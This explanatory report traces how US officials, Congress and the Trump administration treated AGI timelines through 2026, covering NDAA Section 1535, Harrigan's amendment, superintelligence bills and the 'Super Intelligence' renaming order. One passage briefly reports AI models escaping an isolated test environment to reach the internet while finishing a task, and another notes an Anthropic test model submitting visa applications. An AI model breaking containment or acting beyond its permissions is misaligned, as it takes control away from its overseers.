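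More senior figures talked about AI's importance without stating or implying when AGI would arrive. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that heavy regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", a line that Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio quoted in their introduction to the plan. On the day the plan came out, Trump promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world" in AI.

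### Mythos and the actions of May and June 2026

The administration became much more worried about AI in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company chose not to release it broadly. Trump voiced some support for a "kill switch" once it was clear that such abilities threatened the financial system. On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to create an AI working group that could oversee tests of powerful models before their release (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*, a Future of Life Institute statement). The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed this as a recognition that large technology companies cannot regulate themselves.

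Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June. Ball told the Cognitive Revolution that the order mainly creates procedures for repairing flaws in critical software and sets up a voluntary programme in which the government tests new models 30 days before release. The intelligence agencies, in practice mainly the National Security Agency, run the tests, and the details are mostly classified.

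That month the administration also imposed export controls on frontier models, with about 90 minutes' notice. The controls applied to everyone who was not a US person. Users lost access to Fable, another new Anthropic model. Ball thought the controls would confirm a fear he had often heard abroad, that the Americans would switch off their models when they got angry. The controls were also hard to reconcile with Krishnan's aim of getting most of the world to use American AI.

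Senior officials had come to see the risks of existing models very differently, but this is weak evidence that they had changed their minds about when AGI would arrive. Mythos was dangerous because of one set of skills, and an official who thought AGI was 20 years away had as much reason to want the model tested as one who thought AGI was two years away. In July 2025 the White House had also named cyberattacks as a near-term risk and told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for such dangers. According to Ball, cabinet secretaries do not necessarily read every strategy document, and when Mythos frightened them, they reinvented parts of the plan "from first principles". He had by then agreed to join OpenAI, which has an interest in how the government tests models, but his account fits the order of events.

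Krishnan announced on 6 June that he would leave the White House at the end of the month. According to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026), he gave no reason but said he hoped to help tackle some of the large challenges AI poses for the country.

Sacks continued to argue for light regulation, though his exact role was unclear by then. Ma (2026), in Fortune, described him in June as the former AI czar, while Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) called him a White House tech adviser in July. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had just beaten the leading American systems on several benchmarks. A year earlier Sacks had treated models overtaking one another as good news, but he called it "concerning" when a Chinese company did it, and used it as a further argument against regulation. In August he accused Amodei of wanting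 a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state driver-licensing offices known for slow bureaucracy. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety rules, an argument that, like Sacks', does not depend on when AGI arrives.

Four weeks before Trump renamed all AI "Super Intelligence", Vance sounded less enthusiastic about AI than he had in Paris. When a Christian podcaster asked him about the end times, he spoke of a "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted this with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. Vance was uneasy about how people use AI and talk about it as if it were a person, which implies no view on when AGI will come.

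### How the claims of August 2025 have held up

Sacks's most accurate prediction was that no company would pull far ahead of the others. As of December 2026, several developers were still competing closely. But he based the prediction on public models, which did not include Mythos while Anthropic was withholding it.

He was wrong about specialisation, because the leading models have become more general. Ball told the Cognitive Revolution that Fable demolished a 70-page expert rebuttal in a case before the federal energy regulator during the short time he had it.

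The claim that models need heavy prompting and constant checking also looks much weaker now that agents can finish long software jobs from one request. Sacks was right that people still choose most of the goals, but they have less control over how agents pursue them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and gained unauthorised access to the internet, an incident that CNAS called the first of its kind to become public. The models broke out to finish a task rather than to pursue an objective of their own, but they acted far more independently than a tool that waits for the next prompt.

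OpenAI is now pursuing the self-improvement that Sacks mocked. In September 2026 it said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, and it aims to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Ball expects the effects to build up gradually. If he is right, the sudden take-off that Sacks dismissed may never happen. But the conditions for it did not yet exist in August 2025, so it was too early to declare the idea wrong.

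Whether Krishnan was right depends on what he meant by "imminent", which he did not define. If he meant within a year, he was right, because no system had matched people across the full range of cognitive tasks by August 2026. If he meant within five years, the period runs until August 2030, and progress since he wrote makes AGI by then more likely than it looked at the time. Some of the forecasts he called disproved had not yet come due. On 31 August 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that it should be possible to build "powerful AI", the company's term for something close to AGI, by the end of 2026 and to run many copies of it in 2027. This timeline was among the most aggressive in the industry, and its first deadline was still 16 months away.

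## Laws and bills that plan for AGI without giving a date

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AGI but took no position on when, or whether, it would arrive. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises military spending, requires the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. The committee's work includes planning for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI.

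*Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview with Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND, gives the reasoning behind this kind of contingency planning. Mitre, who had helped the Pentagon establish its chief AI office, wrote a paper with Joel Predd on five national security problems that AGI would create. They did not try to guess whether AGI would come in a few years, in a few decades or never. Mitre thought AGI was plausible and argued that its consequences would be so large that the government should think them through beforehand.

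### From the Senate's roadmap to Rounds's bill

In May 2024 four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a roadmap for AI policy. They acknowledged that people disagreed about what AGI is and the threshold for achieving it. They asked Senate committees to define it with help from experts, assess how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and base a policy on the results. In December 2024 the House's bipartisan task force on AI recommended that Congress legislate on AI in small steps as the technology changed, which lawmakers can do without a date for AGI.

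On 31 July 2025, Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican and one of the four senators, introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. The bill included the definition of AGI that the roadmap had asked for, but not the estimate of likelihood. It defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific jobs. This standard is easier to meet than the White House's 2016 definition, which required the full range of tasks rather than "most" of them. The word "potential" lowers it further, since a model might qualify before anyone had shown it doing those tasks.

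Few bills pass by themselves, but Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year. In *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, Kraus (2026) writes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been part of these acts. An early version of the fiscal 2026 act contained Rounds's definition of AGI, but the definition was not in the version that became law on 18 December 2025.

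### Section 1535 clause by clause

The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies. The secretary had until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. The other members are:

- the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau
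- the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget
- the chief digital and AI officer
- representatives of the military departments, defence innovation centres and other parts of the Pentagon, as the secretary sees fit.

Congress gave the committee six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI.
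2. Analyse the "forecasted trajectory", over several time horizons, of AI models and other technologies that could enable AGI.
3. Assess how adversaries might use AI over various periods, including any attempt to develop AGI.
4. Analyse how advanced or general-purpose AI would affect the Pentagon's networks and its commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with limits on misuse, ways for people to override it, measurable goals, and an estimate of the money, staff and infrastructure required.
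6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and develop ways to defend against it.

The committee's duty to analyse trajectories comes closest to an order for a forecast. It covers today's leading models, AI agents, brain-inspired computing, cognitive science, new chip designs and the infrastructure that future systems would need. The word "forecasted" does not specify whose forecasts the committee should use, so it could make its own or summarise what companies and researchers expect. Congress did not specify the time horizons or ask for a probability, and the phrase "could enable" sets no minimum likelihood.

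The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified and public, though it may have a classified annex. If it includes the committee's own estimate of when AGI will arrive, that would be an official forecast, because a Pentagon body would have made it and the department's second-ranking official would have submitted it. The committee could meet its obligations without giving a date, or give dates only in the classified annex.

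Section 1535 defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, which reporters and analysts have described in different ways. Kraus describes AGI as AI that could automate most job functions that now require human thinking. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* quotes IBM's description of AGI as matching or exceeding people "across any task". A system that could do nine-tenths of all office work would count as AGI under Kraus's description but not under IBM's. Unless the committee defines AGI, it will be unclear what any dates in its report refer to.

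The section expires on 31 December 2027. Congress often gives committees an end date to keep them from outliving their usefulness, so the date is not a forecast of whether AGI will have arrived by then. Unless Congress meant to renew the committee's mandate, though, the date fits poorly with a firm expectation of AGI around 2030, because the committee would disband two or three years before it was needed.

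### What changed between the bill and the law

The committee has the same members, co-chairs and three deadlines in the law as in Rounds's bill. Most of the other changes made its work less dependent on AGI.

| Subject | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
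| Definition of AGI | Potential to match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Technology to analyse | The "current trajectory" of technologies that would support AGI | The "forecasted trajectory", over several time horizons, of technologies that could enable AGI |
| Adversaries | Their progress towards the goal of achieving AGI | Their possible uses of AI, including "any pursuit" of AGI |
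| Strategy | How to adopt AGI, with funding methods such as loans and purchase commitments | How to adopt and oversee advanced or general-purpose AI, with ways for people to override it |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Rounds's bill assumed that adversaries were trying to achieve AGI and that the Pentagon would want to adopt it. The enacted version makes neither assumption. Its committee would have useful work even if AGI never arrived, because more advanced AI systems appear every year.

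Congress asked for more forecasting than Rounds had, but removed the definition that would have let people check the forecast. Rounds asked only about the technology's current trajectory, while the final text requires the committee to look ahead over several periods.

### Whether the committee exists

As of 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline, no public material indicated whether the Pentagon had set up the committee or held a meeting, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. It adds that this is not necessarily a bad sign, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), published six days after the deadline, describes the requirement but not what the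 Pentagon had done about it.

Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, has a seat on the steering committee by law. On 14 May 2026 he gave a House subcommittee seven pages of testimony on the Pentagon's AI work, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley 2026). He described the use of AI to select targets in a current military operation, an internal AI platform with 1.2 million users, and a plan for large computing centres on federal land. He mentioned neither the steering committee nor AGI. This suggests that AGI was not a high priority for him, but the hearing was about current programmes, so the committee may still have been active.

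On 3 March 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. His office published the letter in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks wanted the committee to study how well the United States could predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release, and whether it could detect AI development in secret data centres. He also asked whether AI might become so good at AI research that one country could gain a lasting lead. An answer to this last question would bear on AGI timelines more directly than anything Section 1535 requires, because forecasts of early AGI often rely on AI speeding up its own development.

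Basumallik and colleagues write that bodies similar to the committee have pushed the Pentagon to act on software and autonomous systems, and that a deadline for reporting to Congress could do the same for AGI. But they also see ways the committee could fall short. The act provides no dedicated staff or budget, and the members, who already have demanding jobs, may hand the work to subordinates with less authority. Those subordinates might write a report that satisfies Congress while putting off the hard disagreements. The committee may also meet only three or four times before the report is due.

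### Harrigan's plan to limit the spread of AGI

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a much more detailed plan as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. With Honor, a group that supports veterans in politics, had already made a similar but briefer proposal in March. Its list *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) suggested making threats from AGI part of the chief AI officer's job.

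Harrigan's text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative under that officer. Staff would run war games about crises that AGI might cause and plan how to work with AI companies and data-centre operators in such a crisis. They would also define which AI systems would pose a grave threat if an adversary stole them, and plan how to limit the spread of those systems. The plan could borrow from the Department of Energy's rules for Restricted Data, the legal category that protects nuclear weapons secrets. Staff would also assess the value of a secure, Pentagon-led project to build AGI, an idea close to the crash programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024.

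Harrigan defined AGI as systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", including weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, persuasion, research and self-improvement. Matching experts is harder than matching the ordinary human intelligence in Rounds's bill, but covering "a wide variety" of domains is easier than covering "most cognitive tasks". A model that excelled at science and hacking could meet Harrigan's definition even if it lacked some human abilities, for example storing new long-term memories. Pentagon staff would also have to write internal definitions for several tiers of AGI, which would let planners prepare for some dangerous abilities before others.

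The amendment gives no date for AGI, but it would require some forecasting. A team of analysts would keep a classified database of Chinese military AI programmes with "assessed capability timelines", and generals and admirals would take a course covering the projected trajectory of AGI. Because the timelines would be secret and concern China's military programmes, the public would be unlikely to learn from them when the Pentagon expected AGI. Unlike the steering committee, the initiative would have no end date, and it would have its own qualified staff.

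The House adopted the amendment in July 2026, after the House Rules Committee cleared it for the floor as number 153. *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's running list of amendments to the bill, shows that members approved it by voice vote in a bundle of 54, along with amendments on LED lighting on Navy ships and the dietary supplements that troops may take. The list describes Harrigan's amendment as a measure to track Chinese AI and prepare to counter adversaries' AI, without mentioning AGI. A voice vote does not record how each member voted, and some members may not have known that the amendment dealt with AGI, so its adoption is very weak evidence of what the House believed.

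The House then passed the whole bill 216 to 212, as Williams (2026) reports in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. That did not make the amendment law, because the Senate had its own version, *S. 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which the Senate Armed Services Committee had sent to the full chamber in June. In its rules for military AI, the committee stresses human judgement and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to make full use of autonomous weapons, as Liang (2026) describes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. These rules apply to weapons and software already in use or under development, and the Pentagon would need them with or without AGI.

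Negotiators from the two chambers had not released a final text by 4 December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that they had agreed to attach three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harrigan's initiative will become law only if it is in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

### Bills to test or ban superintelligence

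Other members of Congress have written bills about superintelligence. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate. It would bar companies from releasing their most advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, can match or exceed people across most domains, and may be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. Technical writers usually reserve the term for AI far beyond the best humans. The bill's standard for intelligence is about the same as the one Rounds used for AGI, so a system he would call AGI could count as superintelligence under the bill if it was also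 autonomous and able to modify itself. The bill gives no date for when such a system might exist.

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed to ban superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban would cover AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. Either criterion would be enough, so a system that could design a lethal virus but do little else might fall under the ban without being anywhere near AGI.

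Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Some existing models can deceive people, so this part of the bill might apply long before anyone built a superintelligence. The bill would pause development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it.

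Neither sponsor gave a date for superintelligence when they presented the bill. Sanders told reporters it was "fairly insane" that the industry did not know where AI might go next, and he feared a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. His case for a pause relied on this uncertainty and on company leaders' admissions that they were losing control, so a confident timeline would add little to it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

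The bill did not yet have a number when its sponsors announced it. It will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors may find more support in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But Trump told the United Nations in the week the bill came out that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and 56 senators are too few to override a veto.

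### Whether planning shows that legislators expect AGI soon

Congress seldom spends its limited time on distant problems. In 2025 it ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI, which it had not done in 2016, when the White House thought AGI was decades away. This suggests that legislators had come to take an early arrival more seriously. It does not show that they thought an early arrival likely, because high stakes can justify planning for an unlikely event, as with the call for a race to AGI.

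If planning for AGI is cheap, it can be worthwhile even when the odds that the plan will be used are low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI would cost the country $100 billion in accidents, attacks and disruption if the government had no plan and $90 billion if it had one, and that planning costs $100 million. If *p* is the chance that AGI arrives while the plan is still useful, the expected cost in billions of dollars is 100*p* without a plan and 0.1 + 90*p* with one. Planning therefore lowers the expected cost if *p* is above 1%.

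| Chance of AGI while the plan is useful | Expected cost without a plan | Expected cost with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 billion | $0.19 billion |
| 1% | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 10% | $10.0 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 50% | $50.0 billion | $45.1 billion |

The two options cost the same when *p* is 1 per cent, and planning is cheaper when *p* is higher. A senator who thought the chance was 3 per cent and one who thought it was 80 per cent should therefore both vote for the plan, and nobody could tell from their votes which estimate each held. The plan in this example reduces the damage by only a tenth. If it didn't reduce the damage, it would not be worth its cost at any probability.

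Congress passes a defence act every year, so a legislator who thought AGI was far away could have waited beyond 2025 to plan for it, but waiting would have saved little. If the government can borrow at 5 per cent, delaying a $100 million expense by a year saves $5 million. The country would have no plan during that year, and being unprepared costs $10 billion if AGI arrives then. Waiting is the better choice only if the chance of that is below 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000, unless Congress expects to learn something during the year that would make the plan much better.

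Banks gave much the same reason for planning in his letter to Hegseth. He wrote that many experts predict AI "may soon match or surpass human performance across various tasks", and that "we do not know if this progress will occur rapidly or slowly". He concluded that the department should prepare for a variety of possibilities. The letter was meant to get the Pentagon to act, so Banks would have had no reason to mention uncertainty about the pace of progress if he had been sure that AGI was close.

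Congress gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. The same act sets that deadline for a task force on secure computing environments where staff can experiment with AI, so the short deadline is not a sign of alarm. The act also gives the department until January 2028 to finish assessing the major AI systems it already uses, which would be slow if legislators thought that machines might match people at most cognitive tasks before then.

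A more expensive measure can be better evidence of what its supporters expect, but only if they also say how bad they think the outcome would be. Suppose a pause like the one Sanders and Casar propose would cost $1 trillion in lost growth and halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $40 trillion. The pause would be worthwhile if the chance of that catastrophe was above 1 / (0.5 × 40), or 5 per cent. That is five times the threshold for the cheap plan, but still far below an even chance. The threshold would be lower for a catastrophe that killed everyone. Someone who thought superintelligence was improbable could therefore have written the same bill, though Sanders and Casar may think it is very close.

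## "Super Intelligence" as the government's name for AI

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, that made "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for all artificial intelligence. He signed it six days after Sanders and Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, and hours after hosting nearly two dozen technology leaders at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that far exceeds the best humans, but officials who follow the order now use "Super Intelligence" for any AI, including a program that suggests films.

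### What the order requires

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the full text of the order. Under the order, agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting".

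The order applies only as far as the law permits. Agencies need not alter earlier regulations, contracts, grants or presidential actions, and they cannot change the wording of statutes. *AI by any other name?*, an analysis by the lawyer Dickey for a privacy association, concludes that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now but creates a terminology problem for organisations that manage AI risks. An agency's letters to a contractor could use "SI" for what is called "AI" in the contract and the law behind it.

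Trump gave "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence", in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" to pursue goals chosen by people. Such a system also uses inputs from machines and people to perceive its surroundings, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Under the statute, it then automatically turns those perceptions into a model and uses the model to come up with options.

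### A film recommender qualifies

For example, a simple program might suggest films to a streaming service's customers. In its records, 200 customers finished film A. Of those, 150 also finished film B and 40 finished film C.

| Part of the definition | What the program does |
|---|---|
| A machine-based system | Runs on an ordinary computer |
| Objectives that people have set | Tries to suggest films that customers will finish, as its owner instructed |
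| Perceives its surroundings | Records which films each customer finishes |
| Builds a model automatically | Calculates that 75 per cent of people who finished A also finished B, and 20 per cent finished C |
| Uses the model to come up with options | Ranks B above C for the next person who finishes A |
| Makes a recommendation that influences an environment | Puts B at the top of that person's screen |

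The program meets every part of the definition, which does not compare machines with people or set a minimum level of ability. A student could write the program in an afternoon. Online shops have used similar methods since the 1990s, so Super Intelligence, as the order defines it, has existed for decades.

The definition may fit real superintelligence less well than it fits the film program. In 2017 JASON listed the ability to set independent goals as one mark of AGI. A machine that chose all its own goals would arguably not be working towards objectives set by people, so a literal reading of the definition might exclude it. Officials would presumably read the definition more broadly.

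Agencies already use the term for ordinary products. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026).

### Whether Trump declared that superintelligence had arrived

In the order's statement of purpose, Trump wrote that today's most advanced systems do much more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence, and that they help Americans achieve what was previously impossible in science, medicine and "nearly every other domain". As they improve, he wrote, they "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Someone who knew only the technical meaning of "superintelligence" could reasonably conclude from the order's title and this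 statement that the president thought it was here or very close.

The purpose section does not go that far. Trump described people achieving more in nearly every field with the help of machines, rather than machines outperforming people, and systems well short of AGI could provide that help. The word "increasingly" describes a trend and does not specify when the new era begins. Trump also justified the name partly by the technology's "promise" and "potential", which refer to what it might do later.

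The order's use of the term does not declare that superintelligence has arrived, because the term has the meaning given in the definition section, which also covers the film program. Trump told his science adviser to draft a new definition that reflects the capabilities in the purpose section, which suggests he recognised that the borrowed one did not match his description.

*Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* therefore commits the executive branch to a label. As a presidential order, it has as much authority as an executive document can have, but it identifies no event whose arrival anyone could check and gives no date or probability for one.

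### Trump's reasons for the name

Trump's own explanations are mostly about how the words sound. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that when he proposed the change to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he said "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". He called the new term "much more accurate" and said "it sounds much better". In the same speech he dismissed warnings that highly capable systems could "kill us all", though most such warnings are about superintelligence in the technical sense, which is what the term usually refers to.

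A week later, as he previewed the order, Trump said that the technology is "not artificial" but "very powerful", as MeriTalk reported. He told reporters that "artificial" was "a fake word", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and compared artificial intelligence to fake news. He had also offered "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence" as alternatives in a poll on X, which suggests that he was choosing a brand rather than judging whether machines had overtaken people.

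Hindustan Times describes the name change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter limits on the technology and 73 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Trump continued to defend the term as accurate. On 28 November he complained that a Fox News host kept saying "artificial" and wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the new term mandatory because he "likes ACCURACY in language", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. Newsweek's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that on 4 December he repeated that the technology is "not artificial, it's super", then added that it "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.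 That remark is the closest he came to linking the name with a dangerous level of ability, and it gives no date.

He has also often said that AI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, usually crediting the comparison to others with phrases such as "many say". This is a claim about how much AI will matter, so someone could accept it and still expect AGI in 2050, since the Industrial Revolution took several decades.

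### The definition due in November

Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to enact. Kratsios had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI, list the other laws that would need matching amendments, and recommend any further action by the president.

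By early December there was no public sign that he had submitted a proposal. This is weak evidence that he missed the deadline, because the proposal goes to the president and the order does not require anyone to publish it. Giella's article, published eight days after the deadline, still gives the borrowed definition as the current one.

It is not known whether the proposal sets a threshold for what counts as "Super Intelligence". The purpose section gives Kratsios little basis for one, because it would be hard to test whether a system can "amplify human ingenuity", and the phrase arguably covers even a pocket calculator. He could instead keep the present definition and change only the name, or reserve the term for the most capable systems. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* takes the second approach, covering AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range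 of tasks.

If the government defined Super Intelligence by a threshold, such as outperforming experts in most fields, an agency that called a model "SI" would be certifying that the model met it, and somebody would have to run the tests. But systems below the threshold, such as the film program, would have no official name, because agencies can no longer call them AI. The administration would have to bring back the old term for them or invent another one.

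Only Congress can change the statute, but the current definition governs the order only until an act of Congress or a later presidential action replaces it. Trump could therefore adopt a threshold for the executive branch on his own authority.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

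The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The group's report is therefore due around 12 February 2027.

An intelligence chief leads the Force, but none of the published accounts mentions an estimate of when more capable systems will arrive. Its published remit mostly concerns present dangers and who should be responsible for them. Its report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The charter reportedly also includes the question of whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards.

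Clayton told CNBC that he had divided the work among three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael is responsible for reporting and response, Kupor for critical infrastructure, and Ferguson for law enforcement. The Department of Labor handles economic effects. Members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. In an early case, an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, and the Force's leaders responded by warning "all SI companies" about late notification, as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

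A timeline is most likely to appear in a study that the Force commissioned from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study's three subjects are cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". To study how to control AI models, the advisers have to assume something about how capable the models will become, and they might state that assumption in the study. Clayton said that David Sacks, who called AGI overhyped in August 2025, would lead a risk study, apparently this one. Any date in the study would be outside advice until the Force or the president adopted it.

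A forecast in the Force's own report would much more plausibly represent the government's view, especially if the White House published the report after review. However, the intelligence agencies' scale for words such as "likely" might not apply to the report's wording. Clayton heads those agencies, but the Force also includes a consumer regulator and the personnel office.

Clayton's public comments are about competition. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." He didn't specify what the United States should be first to build, whereas the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission named AGI as the goal when it called for a race in 2024.

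Kupor told CNBC that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had tested their products, and he raised the possibility of independent security audits. He argued that slowing down would not stop other countries, according to MeriTalk. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the initiative had no lasting strategy authorized by Congress. Neither side has tied its argument about oversight to a date for AGI.

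The Justice Department has a separate Super Intelligence Task Force, which is easy to confuse with Clayton's group. CNA calls Clayton's group by the same name, and Giella credits Clayton's group with corporate compliance guidance that the Justice Department's task force issued.

The Commerce Department's testing centre also has a new name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It is now called CAISSI, though the added S does not mean that the centre has found a superintelligent model.

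### Compliance and resistance

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a contrary order the next day. He wrote that state agencies would keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". On 1 December Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote on X that starting the following year, Congress would not call AI "SI", except for a language model "close to", or past, "the high bar of super intelligence". That exception would restore the threshold that Trump's definition lacks. Lieu did not predict when such a model would exist.

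Use of the term varies within the executive branch. The State Department has gone furthest. An internal cable extended the wording to emails, speeches and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Yet Giella found that the department's page on Pax Silica, its programme to secure the AI supply chain, opens with "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list had "AI" in their names or descriptions.

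Other agencies used the new name inconsistently in the first weeks. The Pentagon used the old terminology when it announced its Project Meridian programme a day after the order, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "AI" in an interview on 3 October. The National Institutes of Health put up banners to warn visitors that they might see both terms. The Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word in a press release, as researchers write the technical term. This slip matters more than the others for interpreting official statements, because the capitals and the space are the only visible difference between the government's name for AI and the technical term.

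In *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) reported that the Pentagon had adopted the term "super intelligence" by mid-November, though some experts thought it more aspirational than accurate.

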